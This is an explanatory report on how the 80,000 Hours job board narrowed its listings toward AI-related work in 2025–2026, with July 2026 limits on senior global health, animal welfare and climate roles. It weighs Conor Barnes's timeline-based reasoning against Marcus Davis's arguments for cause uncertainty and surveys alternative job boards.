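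Only 45 organisations gave usable answers about the quality of applicants. At those organisations, applicants from the job board made up about 20.8% of the top candidates. The median satisfaction score was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024, even though the board was now sending employers more weak applicants. A larger number of weak applications can also hurt strong candidates. One 80,000 Hours writer who has hired people described having 500 applications and moving on quickly from any that didn't stand out. The published results combine all problem areas, so they don't show whether the focus on AI helped or hurt.

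In February 2026, a forum post called *80,000 Hours says we need more people* asked why well-qualified candidates still struggled to find work. Barnes replied that people with great credentials often didn't fit the jobs, which tended to require particular skills and a lot of background knowledge of AI safety or effective altruism. He added that an organisation working on a neglected problem might not have enough managers to take on more staff.

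The post's author thought this happens whenever employers have plenty of choice. With 300 good applicants, they pick the person who can produce results soonest over someone who might be excellent after a few months of training. Another commenter asked whether organisations that couldn't absorb more people really needed them. Barnes's point about managers suggests that a problem can need far more workers than existing employers are able to hire. More listings would help only if employers could fill them, and more visitors to the board could only increase competition.

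In April 2026, the EA Opportunity Board began listing full-time jobs, which gave people looking for work outside AI another option. It had previously focused on internships, volunteering and part-time work, a niche that dated from before 80,000 Hours concentrated on AI. *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles* (2026) describes how the Centre for Effective Altruism first tested demand by adding "full-time" to the search filters before it had any such jobs to show. "Full-time" became the most popular choice. Staff also found that 48% of visitors weren't using the other main boards. 80,000 Hours and Probably Good both helped supply the listings.

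Monthly visitors to the new service, the EA Opportunity Board, rose from about 1,500 at the start of 2025 to about 7,900 by July 2026. Around 45% of them, or some 3,600 people a month, clicked through to a job. The 80,000 Hours board had recorded about 80,000 clicks a month in 2024. One person can click on many jobs, so its audience wasn't necessarily 20 times larger, but it was probably still much larger.

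## The July 2026 limits on global health, animal welfare and climate roles

In May 2026, two months before it changed the job board's rules, 80,000 Hours published a strategy statement centred on advanced AI. It was concentrating on threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, such as AI systems that seek power, small groups using AI to take control, and pandemics engineered with AI's help. It considered these the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". 80,000 Hours also described itself as cause-neutral, meaning that it would change its priorities if it stopped believing that AI mattered most.

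The job board still covered more causes than the organisation's other programmes. In July, Conor Barnes announced that 80,000 Hours would stop posting mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Under the board's tags, these are jobs for people with five or more years of experience. Staff would still post entry-level and junior roles in these areas, under slightly wider criteria than before, mainly because they hoped the people who took them would later work on AI.

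The rule doesn't affect jobs in biosecurity, nuclear security, effective altruism movement building, or macrostrategy (research on which large-scale problems matter most and how they interact). Barnes thinks all four areas will matter more as AI becomes powerful. He also wants people to keep asking where they can do the most good, even though 80,000 Hours is committed to its current answer. Jobs that combine AI and animal welfare also remain in scope. In July, for example, the EA Opportunity Board listed a senior post at the research group Rethink Priorities studying how AI could affect animal welfare policy.

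A few listings from the June 2024 copy of the 80,000 Hours board show how the rule would work. It would exclude a mid-career research adviser role at Malaria Consortium but allow a junior climate policy analyst role at Future Cleantech Architects in Brussels. Barnes's announcement doesn't mention jobs tagged "multiple experience levels", such as those with a Philippines-based team at Innovations for Poverty Action, or jobs tagged both junior and mid-career, a fairly common combination.

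Barnes said the change hadn't caused a dramatic drop in non-AI roles, but gave no count. Of the 287 biosecurity roles in his 2025 tally, 133 (46%) were only for mid-career or senior people. If the three restricted areas had a similar mix, the rule would remove nearly half their listings, and slightly widening the criteria for junior roles wouldn't make up for that. Those areas may have had fewer senior jobs before the change.

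### Why Barnes changed the rule

Barnes says the AI models of the preceding months improved faster than he had expected, naming Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 and Claude Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. From this he concludes that transformative AI is quite plausible within five years and quite likely by 2040. With so little time left, he thinks it is unlikely to go well by default, so there is a lot of work to do. If AI progress levelled off, jobs in other areas would become relatively more important, but he now considers that very unlikely. He also argues that if transformative AI is close, making it go well is the most important thing anyone can do for human health and animal welfare.

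In March 2025, 80,000 Hours kept non-AI roles partly because adding them took little time away from AI. By July 2026, Barnes was leaving out senior roles even when they were easy to find and check, because he thought experienced people would do much more good elsewhere. He didn't want to keep posting them out of habit, to hold on to part of the audience, or out of obligation to the effective altruism community.

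In the June 2026 version of its FAQ, 80,000 Hours told visitors to treat a role's absence from the board as a neutral signal, since staff might have missed it. But a senior malaria job is now absent because staff have decided not to list that whole category of roles.

The evidence for fast progress is stronger than the case that a good outcome is unlikely by default, which Barnes mostly asserts. A short deadline makes the work more urgent, but it also leaves newcomers less time to learn the field, find a job and affect the outcome.

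The same problem affects the junior roles that remain. Barnes keeps them partly because many charities in the movement teach calibration (being as confident as one's track record justifies) and expected-value thinking (weighing outcomes by their probability), skills he considers very valuable in AI work. But if transformative AI arrived in five years, someone who spent three of them learning these skills at a global health charity would have only two left to use them. The plan makes more sense if transformative AI takes until 2040. Barnes acknowledges that the charities see the purpose of these jobs differently, but he thinks the listings still leave them better off.

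A commenter on the forum post *Broad timelines* offers some support for planning around early dates, putting the chance of AI fully automating AI research and development at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. They expect work aimed at short timelines to stay useful if AI takes longer, and think work that assumes long timelines would be less useful if AI arrives sooner. This would reduce the harm of a wrong forecast for people already working on AI, but not for a malaria charity whose programme director left for an AI job.

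Barnes also answers several objections. He accepts that work in the other areas is more tractable, meaning that extra effort produces more progress, but thinks, without giving figures, that the urgency and importance of AI outweigh this. 80,000 Hours compares problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness, and people often multiply the three scores together. If malaria scored ten times higher than AI on tractability, AI would need a combined score on the other two more than ten times malaria's to rank higher overall.

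Another objection is that some people are better suited to work outside AI. Barnes replies that fit usually depends on the type of role, not the cause, since every area needs people in operations, strategy and communications. This is convincing for an operations manager but much less so for a malaria epidemiologist or a farm animal welfare specialist. The rule affects people with long experience, who are the most likely to have specialised. The reply is also in some tension with Barnes's point in February 2026 that great credentials often weren't enough to make someone a fit.

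Experienced people who take the advice may also find few suitable adverts. In an earlier forum comment, Barnes estimated that more than 80% of senior hires in the effective altruism movement happen without a public posting, compared with about 20% of junior hires. If that is right, charities inside the movement may lose little from the removal of senior listings, though larger employers that recruit openly could lose more.

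### What users clicked on

A narrower board might lose visitors, including some who would have become interested in AI. Barnes thought this risk was acceptable because most of the audience was already interested in AI. He gave figures for people who had used the board since March 2025.

| Roles clicked on | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Only or mostly relevant to transformative AI | 88% |
| A balance | 4% |
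| Only or mostly other roles | 8% |

These figures reflect the board's own promotion of AI roles and leave out anyone who had stopped visiting after the first change. Barnes gave no equivalent figures from before March 2025, which would have shown how much the audience had changed.

The categories may also make people's interests look more one-sided than they were. Someone who clicked on a single job couldn't count as having a balance, so if many visitors clicked only once or twice, more than 4% may have been open to both kinds of work. Barnes uses "non-TAI" to mean global health, animal welfare and climate change, and gives biosecurity as an example of work on risks that transformative AI could make worse. The 88% therefore probably includes some people with little interest in AI safety itself.

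The figures support his claim that the board probably wouldn't lose most of its audience because of the change. Only 12% of users split their clicks evenly or favoured other roles, and some of them were presumably looking for the junior jobs that remain. It is hard to say how many people that is without a total number of users. The May strategy puts the cost of an extra visitor to the board at roughly zero, so in that respect serving them took little money. But Barnes wrote that even a significant fall in engagement wouldn't be enough reason to keep posting roles he found less promising.

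### The case for more doubt

Barnes acknowledges that 80,000 Hours could be wrong. He says Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, has a reasonable case that other roles could do just as much good. In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, Davis (2025) argues that nobody has strong enough evidence to be confident that one cause is best.

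Comparing malaria prevention with preventing a global catastrophe requires deciding how much future people count and whether a small chance of an enormous benefit is better than a near-certain smaller one. Philosophers have long argued over these questions, and every answer has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Davis compares this to a field of biology with ten rival theories and little prospect of decisive evidence. He thinks an outsider should give even the correct theory a probability of not much more than 10%, and certainly not more than 50%.

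Davis also ran an experiment with Rethink Priorities' "moral parliament", a tool that divides resources among projects based on how strongly someone believes in each of several ethical theories. Voting and bargaining rules are among the many ways to combine the theories' recommendations. With the same beliefs and facts, some methods gave at least 75% of the resources to global health, others to animal welfare and others to preventing global catastrophes. Under one voting rule, adding a tenth project to a list of nine changed the results substantially. Slight risk aversion tended to favour global health and animals. Because the projects were invented, the experiment can't establish the right split, but it shows how easily a ranking can change.

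Davis is just as doubtful of anyone who is certain that global health or animal welfare comes first. He thinks this uncertainty is a reason to spread effort across causes, but he doesn't argue for this at length or say what any particular organisation should do.

Barnes's reasons for the July decision are mostly forecasts about AI, while Davis's doubts are mostly about values. Better models can make the forecasts more convincing without resolving those doubts. If transformative AI arrives early, part of the disagreement goes away, because many of the people and animals it affects will already be alive, so the case for working on it depends less on how much future generations count. The case still depends on how someone weighs a small chance of influencing AI's course against a much higher chance of preventing deaths from malaria.

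*July ’25 EA Newsletter Poll* (2025), a forum poll about Davis's essay, pointed out that there is no neutral position, because anyone who wants to act has to pick a cause, and that this choice probably affects how much good they do more than anything else. Hayley Clatterbuck, a philosopher who gave Davis feedback on the essay, doubted in a separate discussion that AI projects always outweigh others. She added that the right priority also depends on what others already fund and what one is especially good at. By her reasoning, 80,000 Hours could sensibly specialise in AI if other groups covered other causes well.

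Barnes knew the news would be unwelcome to many organisations the board had supported for years, and he apologised to them. None of the affected charities seems to have responded publicly, so it isn't clear how many applicants they expect to lose.

### The board in late 2026

On 31 August 2026, the 80,000 Hours board had 909 open roles, slightly more than the 897 in June 2024. The total doesn't show how many were in each problem area, and there is no comparable count from just before the July decision. AI roles could have replaced global health roles, or the mix could have changed less than one might expect from the new rule.

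In November 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board's page of recommended organisations had 54 entries, 47 of them labelled "AI safety & policy". Most of the others worked on biosecurity or building effective altruism. Three AI companies had 95 open roles between them, all in safety, policy or security.

| Employer | Open roles, June 2024 | Open roles, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 39 | 39 |
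| OpenAI | 16 | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 or fewer | 28 |

No global health or animal welfare charity appeared on the organisations page. In June 2024, four organisations working on global poverty and health were among the board's largest employers: GiveDirectly with 19 roles, Malaria Consortium with 17, One Acre Fund with 14 and Evidence Action with 13. Their 63 listings outnumbered the 55 at Anthropic and OpenAI. But Barnes had refocused the organisations page on AI in 2025, so the July rule doesn't explain why they are missing from it. They may still have junior jobs on the main list.

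### Where to find the other roles

The July announcement recommends Probably Good, Animal Advocacy Careers and the EA Opportunity Board, and the job board now links to them more prominently. Barnes said he had been working with all three so that they could keep supporting the organisations his board used to help.

In a discussion under *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles*, Probably Good suggested 80,000 Hours for people interested in AI, Probably Good for those who want a wide range of causes, and the EA Opportunity Board for those who want more confidence in a job's impact. Probably Good also marks about 20% of its roles as highlights for this last group. Barnes agreed and added Animal Advocacy Careers for animal welfare. But an organiser of Cambridge's effective altruism group said that recommending many boards made conversations with job-seekers harder, and wondered why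 anyone would need more than the EA Opportunity Board, which already carried most of 80,000 Hours' full-time roles and most of Probably Good's highlights. Probably Good replied that many worthwhile jobs weren't among its highlights, and that a less prominent job might suit some people better.

The EA Opportunity Board's page *Effective altruism jobs* gives a breakdown by area for June 2026, just before the new rule. The closest comparison is with the 80,000 Hours board two years earlier.

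| Problem area | 80,000 Hours, June 2024 | EA Opportunity Board, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety & policy | 264 | 107 |
| Global health & development | 202 | 92 |
| Climate change | 61 | 10 |
| Animal welfare | 54 | 35 |

The EA Opportunity Board had 137 labels in the three restricted areas, less than half the 317 that 80,000 Hours had in 2024. In August 2026, its homepage still listed 80,000 Hours and Probably Good as the sources of most of its opportunities. Because 80,000 Hours no longer looks for senior global health jobs, Probably Good and the Centre for Effective Altruism have to find more of them, although charities can also submit jobs directly.

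The EA Opportunity Board's growth in visitors is little evidence of whether it has replaced the lost reach, because nearly all of that growth came before Barnes's decision could have sent people there. Adding full-time roles in April seemed to make the board more useful. The share of visitors clicking through to a role rose from about 32% to 45%, though staff made other improvements around the same time. In a small survey, 36 of 45 people said they would be very disappointed to lose the board. The Centre for Effective Altruism was hiring someone to run and expand it.

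Probably Good has also grown quickly. Supported by a large grant in late 2024, it helped more than 85 people move into impactful careers over about a year and a half, 17 times as many as in its previous evaluation period. The fundraising group FarmKind thanked Probably Good for finding FarmKind's first hire. The 85 moves cover all of Probably Good's programmes, including one-to-one advice, whereas 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found opportunities through its job board alone in 2024. A reader asked how Probably Good separated the moves it had caused from those that would have happened anyway, a problem that also affects 80,000 Hours' figures.

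Climate job listings have the least obvious replacement. None of the three recommended boards specialises in climate, and the EA Opportunity Board had only ten climate jobs in June. The 80,000 Hours FAQ had pointed readers to Climatebase, which lists jobs at climate technology companies and nonprofits, but Barnes left it out of his July recommendations.
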